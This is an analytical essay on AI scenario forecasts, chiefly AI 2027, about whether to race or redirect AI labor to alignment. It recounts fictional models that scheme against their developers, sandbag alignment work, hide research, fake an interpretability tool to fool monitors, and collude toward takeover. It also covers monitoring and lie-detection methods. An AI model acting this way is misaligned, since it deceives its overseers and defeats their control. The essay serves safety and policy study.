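# How AI scenario forecasts depict the choice between racing and redirecting AI labor to alignment

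## What is the choice, and who has written scenarios about it?

An AI scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how the development of artificial intelligence might unfold, written as a forecast, an argument or a recommendation. Several long scenarios have appeared since 2024, and they tend to reach a point where AI systems do most of the work of AI research and progress has become very fast. Someone must then decide whether to keep using that AI labor to make systems more capable, or to slow down and put much of it to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals and follow the principles its developers intend. The decision is hard mainly because a rival is usually close behind.

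### How AI systems could come to do the research

AI research is a loop in which someone has an idea for a better way to train a model, writes the code, runs an experiment on specialised chips, and uses the results to decide what to try next. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, AI systems take over the coding first. They develop "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running, later because the feedback is slow and there is less data to learn from. One milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. A later one is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the same for every cognitive task in AI research.

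Once an AI system can do a job, its developer can copy it. AI labor is the research work that these copies do. Computing power limits this labor because both the copies and the experiments they design need chips to run on. In June 2027 of the scenario, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its research model and another 25% for experiments.

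The copies then help to build a better research model, which speeds up work on the next one. This feedback could cause a rapid acceleration called an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea decades ago, and Leopold Aschenbrenner quotes him at the start of *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues there that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The process could end in superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. How fast this would happen is very uncertain. *AI 2027* has AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything within a year, but it also treats a pace five times slower or faster as plausible.

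### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027* uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how much AI labor speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week of research with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, so it can stay low even when the AI workforce is enormous. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but its multiplier is only 4 because coding is not the only limit on research.

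The multiplier covers algorithms, meaning better ways to turn computing power into performance. It leaves out progress that comes from buying more chips, which the authors put at about half of the total. If algorithms move $m$ times faster and the supply of chips grows at its usual pace, then overall progress speeds up by roughly

$$\frac{m + 1}{2}.$$

With $m = 10$ that gives 5.5, and the scenario accordingly has a multiplier of 10 speed up total progress by "about 5x".

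The multiplier is also a ratio of speeds, so it doesn't measure how much progress is left to make. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years, AI labor with a multiplier of 100 would hit them in about 18 to 36 days, and progress would stop there.

The definition also gives no figure for alignment, and work on making models trustworthy may not speed up tenfold just because work on making them more capable does.

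### Why the same labor can do either job

Alignment research is also machine-learning research, in which people write code, train models and run experiments on them. For example, researchers may deliberately train a model to misbehave to check whether their tests would catch a dangerous one. A system that can do capability research should have most of the skills needed for this work. Aschenbrenner relies on this in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, where developers use automated researchers for alignment as well as capabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats automating alignment research as an especially important case of what he calls "AI for AI safety", the use of AI labor to make civilization better at handling the alignment problem.

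AI systems can already do some alignment research on a small scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to counter ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. But the researchers chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, and they say it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research brings aligned AI any closer. This is a concern for the scenarios because much of alignment research lacks the clear measures of progress that capability research has, and the AI doing the research may be the system whose honesty is in doubt.

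OpenAI adopted a version of the idea before any of these scenarios appeared. In July 2023 Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, set out the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). A new team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align stronger and stronger systems. Since the automated researcher would need aligning too, the plan began with that:

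1. Develop a training method that still works when people can't easily judge the output, partly by having AI systems help with the judging.
2. Validate the result by searching automatically for problematic behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Stress-test the whole procedure on models that the team has deliberately misaligned.

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and it promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. (If the company's stock of chips kept growing, that would be a shrinking share of the total.)

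Later scenarios rely heavily on this plan. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and the "default plan" in *Situational Awareness* is similar. People would align somewhat-superhuman systems with techniques they can develop now, and those systems would then work out how to align much stronger ones. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain "follows the Leike & Sutskever (2023) playbook". It trains its model to follow a written specification, monitors it, and, once convinced that the model is broadly aligned, uses it to align the next one. The plan therefore depends on OpenBrain having good reasons to be convinced. But when OpenBrain reaches that step, the model's good behavior is about as consistent with the model biding its time as with the training having worked.

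### What a close rival does to the decision

Chips running alignment experiments aren't available for capability experiments, and a rival that skips the alignment work can use all its chips to catch up. A developer's or country's lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. Spending the lead means using that time to go slower or to do alignment research, which lets the rival close the gap.

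In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" parts of it for extra alignment work, but that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety at all. He thinks safety might require a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could stop for that long and still lead by a year and a half, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind.

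He also believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps even with a lead of only months. The pressure to race would be real even if he is wrong, as long as the people deciding believe this or suspect that the other side does.

A higher multiplier means that a pause gives up more capability progress. At a multiplier of 10, halting capability research for a month forgoes ten months of algorithmic progress at the human pace. That month might also produce a great deal of alignment research, provided that the AI labor is actually moved to alignment and does the work honestly. A pause therefore gives up the most progress at about the time when it could be most useful, which is some reason to care how large the lead is before the explosion starts.

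### Three decisions that look like one

The choice involves three decisions, and a developer can make any one of them without the others. Scenarios often present them as a single vote between slowing down and racing.

One step is to slow capability work, for example by halting a training run or capping how strong the next system may be. This only provides more time. If the idle chips went to serving customers, nobody would learn anything about alignment.

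Another decision is whether to redirect, which means moving a substantial share of AI labor, computing power and staff from making AI more capable to alignment research. Redirection normally slows capability work as a side effect, by an amount that depends on the share moved. The superalignment plan was a modest redirection with no slowdown announced. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness also separates redirection from slowing down, presenting the commitment of a large fraction of computing power to alignment as an alternative to the six-month delay.

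The remaining decision is which AI system to trust with the work. A developer that is suspicious of its strongest model can shelve it and return to an older one that is weaker but easier to understand. In *AI 2027*, the safety team proposes shelving the newest model, bringing back its predecessor, and having the predecessor design a transparent successor, even if that successor is less capable.

Which item on the list matters most depends on what is wrong with the model. If the model is honest but alignment is difficult, more labor and more time should help. If it is quietly sabotaging the alignment research that might expose it, as the newest model in *AI 2027* does, doubling its hours on alignment helps very little, and replacing it matters most. The developer may not know which situation it is in, so much depends on the trigger, the event or evidence that forces the decision, and on whether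 it reveals which problem the developer has.

### The scenarios and what they are for

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argues that human-level AI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible", that the United States and its allies must keep a lead over China, and that they may need to use part of that lead to work on safety. He also expects a government project, in which a state directs or absorbs the leading AI developers. The abstract for his talk in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) puts the project's start in 2027 or 2028. By the time of that talk he had founded an investment firm focused on human-level AI, so he had a financial stake in the forecast.

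*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the forecast with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. When they published it, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for such systems, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

A shorter scenario from early 2026 keeps the premises and timeline of AI 2027 but makes two main changes. The leading company has two American competitors a month behind it, and its misaligned model fights back when people try to shut it down. The scenario came out of a training programme for alignment researchers, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland, and was designed to test how much those two changes alter the story. It also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat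 more competent, which makes it harder to attribute differences from AI 2027 to the two main changes.

The newest scenario is *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on July 9, 2026, and listed Kokotajlo and Larsen among its six authors. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its announcement, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The agreement depends on verification, the means by which each country checks that the other is complying.

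Three of these four scenarios come from overlapping groups of people. Kokotajlo and Larsen worked on both of the large scenarios from 2025 and 2026, Alexander wrote parts of both, and people in their circle helped with the one in between. Agreement among these three therefore counts for less than agreement among three separate teams.

### Reading a forecast beside a recommendation

AI 2027 depicts a committee that hesitates because a rival is two months behind, as a prediction that real people in that position would probably hesitate. Plan A depicts an American president offering China a deal, as advice rather than a prediction. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices because the story says so, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. China's acceptance of the deal is therefore a prediction,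 and the authors had to argue for it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. The announcement is more hopeful and calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a conditional forecast. It describes how redirection would probably go if it went well, so it isn't evidence that redirection probably would go well. *AI 2027* presents the race ending, which was written first, as the more plausible outcome. The slowdown ending came from returning to the branching point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control instead. *AI 2027* says outright that this ending is not a recommended roadmap, though it considers slowing down the better of the two choices.

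## What brings AI 2027 to a vote on slowing down?

The vote in *AI 2027* is in October 2027. By then OpenBrain has spent six months relying on models whose honesty it couldn't confirm, and the American government has passed up two chances to slow down. The October debate is mostly about one model, Agent-4, but it is heavily influenced by these earlier decisions.

### April: a model that nobody can check

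OpenBrain makes its models harder to check in March, when it builds Agent-3. Earlier models reasoned in written text, which researchers could read. Agent-3 reasons in long lists of numbers that carry far more information than text, so researchers must ask it to translate them or study them with limited tools. AI 2027 says that real AI systems might still think in mostly honest English when they take over AI research. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

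In April the safety team applies OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan to Agent-3, with mixed results:

1. The training partly works. Agent-3 isn't scheming against the company, but it tries to produce what looks good to OpenBrain, which isn't always what is good.
2. The team tests whether the training worked, and the tests can't settle it. Most people with access to the model decide that it did work, since they have no specific evidence that it didn't.
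3. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to help align the next model anyway.

In AI 2027, tests can't settle whether Agent-3 is honest. Early in training, it sometimes fabricates data. It does so less often later, either because it has become more honest or because it has become better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can tell true answers from false ones and train it accordingly, but it still tells people what they want to hear on questions that nobody can check. People also need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so the older Agent-2 helps supervise it.

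In April, the general attitude at OpenBrain is that its alignment techniques seem to work in practice, so anyone who objects must show that something is wrong. OpenBrain holds no vote then, but the same attitude makes it hard to stop in September, when the stakes are much higher.

The third step then fails without any sabotage, even though AI labor is plentiful. Agent-3 more or less tries to align its successor, Agent-4, but runs into the same problems as the human researchers. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge don't want to give up performance for safety. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capability research, partly because it trained on lots of capability research and hardly any alignment research. It has also absorbed the company's optimism.

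### June to August: two chances to slow down

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises from 4 in March to 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed. A multiplier of 50 means the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, so each week people spend debating whether to stop, with the model still running, favors racing.

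The first chance to slow down comes in July. The trailing American companies, whose models are approaching what OpenBrain had in January, push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the President on its side, and asking for regulation only once they are losing probably weakens their case. Explaining this part of the story to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo guessed that the leading company would deliberately frighten the President with demonstrations early in 2027, then lobby him to cut red tape and maybe slow its competitors a little.

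OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at any cognitive job) and releasing a cheaper version of Agent-3. 25% of the public approve of the company and 60% disapprove.

The second chance comes from China in August. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10. China has 10% of the world's computing power for AI, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. China fears losing the race, so it has a natural interest in an arms control treaty. Its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. American officials consider what a treaty could look like and how to monitor one, but they prefer to try to extend their lead.

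The White House also draws up contingency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to take the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. Another is for military strikes on Chinese datacenters. A much smaller group of officials plans for an AI system going rogue, which most people in government consider unlikely. Nobody is sure what such a plan would look like. The government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for datacenters where anyone detects something suspicious, but nobody uses it when the safety team does so in September.

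The two-month gap in AI 2027 is slightly odd. DeepCent is progressing at about half of OpenBrain's pace in August, so the gap should be growing, yet it is still two months in October. At half speed, DeepCent would also need roughly four months, not two, to reach the point where OpenBrain stopped. That estimate may overstate how much time OpenBrain has, since DeepCent would speed up as its models improved and OpenBrain would lose further ground by going back to a weaker model. Nobody in the story does this calculation, even though the case against slowing down depends heavily on the size of the gap.

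### September: the signs against Agent-4

Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and unlike Agent-3 it is working against the company. It plans to align its successor to itself instead of to OpenBrain's specification. The reader knows this from the narration, but OpenBrain has only indirect evidence:

- Some checks suggest that Agent-4 is holding back on certain alignment tasks.
- Tools that monitor the model's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either.
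- Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming if it were happening.

Each anomaly could be an ordinary quirk of a system nobody fully understands. The monitoring tools are known for false alarms, and the experiments on other models don't show that Agent-4 itself is misaligned. The less worried people at OpenBrain also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 couldn't do much harm inside a secure datacenter with Agent-3 watching it.

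That last argument is weak, because Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily operation, including its cybersecurity, and has a good sense of how to look good to Agent-3. The experiments also matter more than the skeptics allow. If the tests would miss a scheming model, passing them is very little evidence that a model isn't scheming, and most of the confidence from April came from models passing tests. The evidence removes much of the reason to believe that Agent-4 isn't scheming, though it doesn't prove that it is.

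The vote in AI 2027 depends on someone catching Agent-4's scheming, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody at a real developer would catch it. Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman, especially at coding and AI research, and they don't know how much effort or expertise a leading company would put into looking. They are also unsure how much a misaligned model would need to sabotage and lie to shape its successor. It might need to do very little, which would leave little to find.

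### Why OpenBrain doesn't stop by itself

The alignment researchers circulate an internal memo setting out their concerns. In tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. Company leaders are interested but don't do so, because they can't be sure that Agent-4 is dangerous and they believe that a unilateral pause could give China the lead and, with it, control over the future.

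That reasoning has some merit, since a pause could give up a great deal for nothing if the alarms are false. But it sets a very high standard of proof, and a capable scheming AI would try to keep that proof from appearing. Kokotajlo told Patel that the evidence is concerning but not a "smoking gun", and that this, together with the race, is why the company carries on in one version of the story.

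Who is involved in the decision also matters. In January, OpenBrain first restricts knowledge of its best model to a small group, which includes 200 of its own researchers. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, 140 of them work on capabilities and 10 on alignment. The group also includes 50 government officials, five of them from the government's AI safety institute. In May the government requires security clearances, and some people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or lose their jobs for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Meanwhile, the company's leaders increasingly take strategic advice from Agent-3, a model whose answers tend to be what people want to hear.

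Scott Alexander offered a further reason in the same interview with Patel. Ten years ago, he said, people would have called it a serious warning sign if an AI system ever lied to them. Now AI systems lie all the time, and everyone, himself included, dismisses it because they understand how the training produced the lie. He expects this to continue, with each new failure looking like a natural result of training that someone can then train away. If so, a memo about strange readings from Agent-4 would reach people who had already explained away many earlier ones.

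Nobody outside OpenBrain can easily overrule its leaders either. Kokotajlo and Lifland think only the executive branch could stop the company at this point, since Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little. The White House knows about the model, but it has spent the summer trying to win the race.

### What the leak adds

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The leak contains no new evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, but it alerts many people who can make it harder for OpenBrain to ignore the evidence it already has.

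Besides misalignment, the newspaper reports that Agent-4 has alarming bioweapons and persuasion capabilities and could automate most white-collar jobs. The public was already suspicious of AI, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots add to the backlash. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits, joined by China, to demand a pause.

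In AI 2027, the White House is already nervous because the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised it over the past year. Concerns about misalignment, job losses and OpenBrain becoming too powerful together lead it to tighten its control. The concerns about jobs and OpenBrain's power would be just as serious if Agent-4 were perfectly honest.

The backlash to the leak draws attention to whether the model is honest, but it doesn't help people answer that question. False alarms about an honest model could have led to much the same memo and headlines, and there would have been no memo if a dishonest model had set off no alarms.

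Kokotajlo has also given reasons to expect a real leak to work less well. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that company leaders will confide in the White House, partly to protect themselves against whistleblowers. If the President first hears about a dangerous project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down. If he is already part of the project, he is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor, and his staff can help suppress or discredit the story. OpenBrain has kept the President informed since early in the year, so by this reasoning the leak in *AI 2027* works better than expected. Perhaps it succeeds because it reaches the press and Congress, and because the White House is already frightened.

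In the same essay, Kokotajlo argues that companies should tell the public much more, much earlier. They would publish their internal capabilities and their reasons for thinking their systems are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models under monitoring. He expects that the same small, biased group would still make the final decisions, but that far more people would examine the evidence and a wider range of people would join the debate. In AI 2027, a leaked memo leads to public debate, but outside researchers don't get to study Agent-4 before the committee votes.

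### The Oversight Committee and the case put to it

In AI 2027, the White House gains a role in running OpenBrain by expanding a contract that the Department of Defense has had with the company since 2026. The expanded contract creates an Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and several government employees, to manage the company jointly. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that the two sides amend the existing contract, but they aren't at all confident that the government would use this type of contract. The White House also considers replacing the CEO with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense protests from employees. It then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control and that the government has now established much-needed oversight.

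Kokotajlo described the committee to Patel as a bargain. The White House can threaten to take control of the company with emergency powers, and the CEO can threaten to fight back in court and in public. Each would rather avoid that fight, so they sign a contract setting out who decides what. The President appoints some members, and the CEO and his people hold other seats. The committee therefore divides power between two parties that both helped run the race, and it is not an independent safety board. It is still the first body in the story where company leaders can lose a vote on whether to continue.

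The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, even inside the company. Research that would once have taken years now takes weeks, which they consider far too fast. Agent-4 may be misaligned, and every part of the project relies on it. They say that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI systems taking over.

Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. By October, a treaty would have to be negotiated at the last minute partly because American diplomats had not acted on China's overtures in August.

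The worried researchers say that Agent-4 *may* be misaligned, and their opponents say that nobody has shown that it is. Both can be right, so they disagree mainly about what to do while nobody knows. If OpenBrain stops and Agent-4 turns out to be honest, the United States may lose its lead. If it continues and Agent-4 is scheming, humans may lose control of the system that is designing its own successor, with no second chance to correct the mistake. This comparison is less persuasive to anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would also be permanent, as many people in the fictional White House seem to.

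The CEO pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. This plan works best if Agent-4 is basically honest and has a few bad habits. If Agent-4 is scheming, more training may mostly teach it to stop setting off the alarms, as OpenBrain's experiments on misaligned models suggest. In his conversation with Patel, Kokotajlo called this kind of fix a "shallow patch" that makes the warning signs go away.

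Even with more monitoring, OpenBrain would be relying on monitors much less capable than Agent-4. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an example in which OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, with a system that needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4. That system could examine about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. Using more computing power would increase that share.

The story splits at the vote. In one version, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, which the AI Futures Project attributes to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. OpenBrain finds conclusive evidence against Agent-4 only after that vote.

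## What follows each vote in AI 2027?

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company, and almost everyone is dead by the end of 2030. In the other, two members vote differently, so the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and by the end of 2030 people are settling the solar system.

### The race: fixes that hide the problem

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain tells the public that extra safety measures will make its AI more capable and more trustworthy. In practice, it edits the model's specification and lightly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders take this as success. Agent-4 still has the same goals, but it now pursues them more cautiously.

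The safety team keeps looking for signs of misalignment, but it is badly outmatched. OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the model, against 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed. The researchers also have many copies of Agent-3, which can code experiments quickly. But people still have to judge the results, so more copies wouldn't help much.

Weaker models flag some of Agent-4's lies. When people ask about them, Agent-4 replies that the research is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the research is that complicated, which makes the excuse hard to refute. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, but the company ignores them, as it did the earlier ones.

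### Alignment research for Agent-4's benefit

In the race ending, Agent-4 does a huge amount of alignment research in order to align its successor, Agent-5, to itself. At first it knows little more than the human researchers about how an AI system's goals work. It also has a confusing mixture of drives and isn't sure which are its real goals. It puts that question off by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

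Research into aligning a model to Agent-4 looks very similar to research into aligning a model to a specification, so Agent-4 can do most of it openly. It disguises the rest, perhaps by hacking some of the servers it runs on. The research succeeds, so a shortage of AI labor isn't why OpenBrain loses control. Telling Agent-4 to spend more time on alignment might even have helped it finish this research sooner.

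By November, Agent-4 understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself as Agent-5, and OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of the new model. OpenBrain keeps its monitoring system, but Agent-3 and Agent-4 are slower and more expensive to run than Agent-5. Paying more for a less capable monitor is hard to justify, so the much older Agent-2 does most of the monitoring.

Agent-5 also has a good idea of what evidence would make the committee stop, and it keeps that evidence from appearing. In one example from the notes to *AI 2027*, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

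The scenario is a strong argument against waiting for better evidence. In October the evidence about Agent-4 is ambiguous, but much of it comes from signs that Agent-4 failed to hide. A month later, the committee has more reassuring evidence but much less reason to believe it, because a far more capable system heavily influences what the committee sees.

### China's offer in November

DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China is desperate for both sides to slow down. The General Secretary knows that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him by arguing that the models are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues.

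In October, the main argument against slowing down is that America would lose its lead. By November, that argument is much weaker because the lead has grown and the rival is offering to stop too, but the decision is the same. The President is fairly consistent if he believes that Agent-5 is trustworthy and that winning would be safe, which he does partly because Agent-5 has arranged the evidence.

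In the race ending of AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly regain control. During 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same claim about the United States in Beijing. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace deal in which Consensus-1, a successor they design together, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AI systems, though people believe it wants both countries to flourish. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

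Kokotajlo and his co-authors are unsure about a key premise of that last step, because they think it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care somewhat about people's well-being. If it did, more people might survive, but humans would still have lost control in 2027.

### The slowdown: catching Agent-4 in a lie

After voting to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 exchange thoughts directly, but it doesn't shut Agent-4 down immediately. The half a million copies must now write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything. Agent-4 has already told many lies, and separate copies must invent new ones to support them. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but they raised so many false alarms that people ignored them.

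The company also vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. In *AI 2027*, this quintuples the total expertise, which fits the earlier figure of about ten researchers, since forty more would make fifty. The newcomers also reduce groupthink.

The team then questions Agent-4 much as police question suspects in separate rooms. It takes frozen versions of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them, and asks each one the same questions about its past research. Every version claims that its techniques are too complicated for humans to understand, which is the simplest lie to settle on without communicating. But the questioners are experts who keep asking about details, and the versions start to contradict each other.

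The team concludes that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, which is the problem of working out how a neural network thinks from its internal structure. Agent-4 hid its discoveries so that it could use them to align its successor to itself. This finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down. (Kokotajlo and his co-authors add that it would be far more than enough evidence for most people.)

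OpenBrain gets this proof only because it slows down first. Locking the memory and questioning isolated versions both interfere with Agent-4's normal work, so a company going at full speed would be reluctant to do either. A developer that demands proof before slowing down may never get it.

### A weaker model that people can read

The enlarged alignment team explores dozens of ideas and puts the most resources into faithful chain of thought. This means making the model reason in English and never rewarding it for nice-looking thoughts, because such rewards could teach it to write harmless text while planning something else.

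The result is a new model, Safer-1, which starts from Agent-2's early training and leaves out the unreadable lists of numbers that later models used for reasoning. Other software rewords its thoughts, which makes it hard for the model to hide coded messages in them. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in largely the same way as Agent-4. It is much less dangerous because people can read its thoughts and would quickly notice any substantial plot. They can also see exactly how it is misaligned. Unlike with Agent-3, the team can check whether an idea worked by reading the model's thoughts.

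This is less reassuring because the plan for moving away from Agent-4, which nobody trusts, depends partly on Agent-4's own work. According to a note in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1 because research is now too fast for unassisted humans and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. Agent-4 has an obvious motive to sabotage this work. In the main text, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models to continue the research, so Agent-4 presumably helps for a while under close watch.

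### What the weaker model costs

Agent-4 could make algorithmic progress 70 times faster, while Safer-1 could barely make it 20 times faster. A month of research would therefore yield 70 months of progress at the ordinary human pace with Agent-4, but only 20 with Safer-1. Switching from Agent-4 to Safer-1 gives up 50 months of ordinary progress every month, even if Safer-1 does only capability research.

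What this costs against a rival two months behind depends on how fast the rival is going. Here is a simple calculation, with these assumptions:

- DeepCent follows OpenBrain's path exactly two months later. Its multiplier is therefore 25 in October, 50 in November and 70 in December.
- Each multiplier stays the same for a whole month, with no diminishing returns.
- OpenBrain makes no capability progress in October, while it investigates Agent-4 and trains Safer-1. It then progresses at a multiplier of 20.
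- Neither side gets more chips.

OpenBrain starts October ahead by the progress it made in August and September, when its multipliers were 25 and 50. That is a lead of 75 months of ordinary progress. Each month the lead changes by

$$m_{\text{OpenBrain}} - m_{\text{DeepCent}}.$$

The table's last column assumes American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25%, the scenario's estimate for December. All figures are in months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

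| Month | OpenBrain's progress | DeepCent's progress | Lead at end of month | Lead if cyberattacks slow DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 0 | 25 | 50 | 56 |
| November | 20 | 50 | 20 | 39 |
| December | 20 | 70 | −30 | 6 |

DeepCent catches up before mid-December without the cyberattacks and almost catches up by the end of the month with them. *AI 2027* has the two companies roughly level in December, so its numbers are reasonably consistent. If OpenBrain had raced at a multiplier of 70 instead, it would have been 120 months ahead at the end of October.

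The first assumption is the most doubtful. DeepCent is short of chips, so its multiplier might not rise as quickly as OpenBrain's did. If the multiplier stayed at 25 until the end of the year, OpenBrain would still be 40 months ahead, having lost slightly less than half of its lead. But the starting figure of 75 months is probably too high, since Safer-1 lacks the design that made Agent-4 so capable and can't use all of the progress behind Agent-4.

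A rival can also close a lead faster than the lead's length in calendar time suggests. With a multiplier of 25, the rival needs three months to make 75 months of ordinary progress, and with a multiplier of 70 it needs just over one.

### Buying back the lead

In November, OpenBrain thinks its approach is working but needs a way to protect its remaining lead. The President negotiates with the other American AI companies, whose leaders want to keep their power and are much less confident in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain is. They agree to a mild form of nationalization in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

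The President then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the most advanced projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power for AI rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70%, but the other 20% or so is scattered among small clusters, in critical use, or too hard to secure. DeepCent has about 10%, so OpenBrain goes from having twice as much computing power as DeepCent to having five times as much.

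American officials first drew up this plan in August to win the race. In the slowdown ending, it supports alignment work, because more chips let a company using a weaker model make up for some of the lost speed.

The plan depends heavily on the companies not suing and accepting token payments for their chips. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think it would be a political and legal nightmare if the chief executives resisted. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that the leading company would be so far ahead. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he argues that the major companies are roughly level and expects them to stay that way, partly because researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. If he is right, companies would have much more to lose by handing over their chips than the trailing companies do in the scenario.

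The merger also gives very few people a lot of power. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. A few of them fantasize about taking over the world, for example by secretly training the AI systems to be loyal to them. Some of those who could try have moral objections, and others fear betrayal by their allies or the AI systems.

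Safer-1's readable thoughts help here too, since a method that detects hidden plots can also detect hidden loyalties. Under the committee's own rules, the full committee must approve changes to the specification, and every member can read the logs of the other members' conversations with the models.

### How OpenBrain aligns Safer-2

Hundreds more alignment researchers join the project in December, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. To build it, OpenBrain tries many training environments. Researchers read each resulting model's thoughts, compare them with the specification, change the training and try again, producing many misaligned models along the way.

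AI 2027 lists in its notes some techniques that OpenBrain might use. The company could limit what a model knows about its own situation during parts of training, to make it harder for the model to fake good behavior, or have models debate each other. It could also devote something like 40% of its computing budget to alignment training instead of 1%. The 40% figure is only an example, but it gives some idea of how large a redirection Kokotajlo and his co-authors have in mind.

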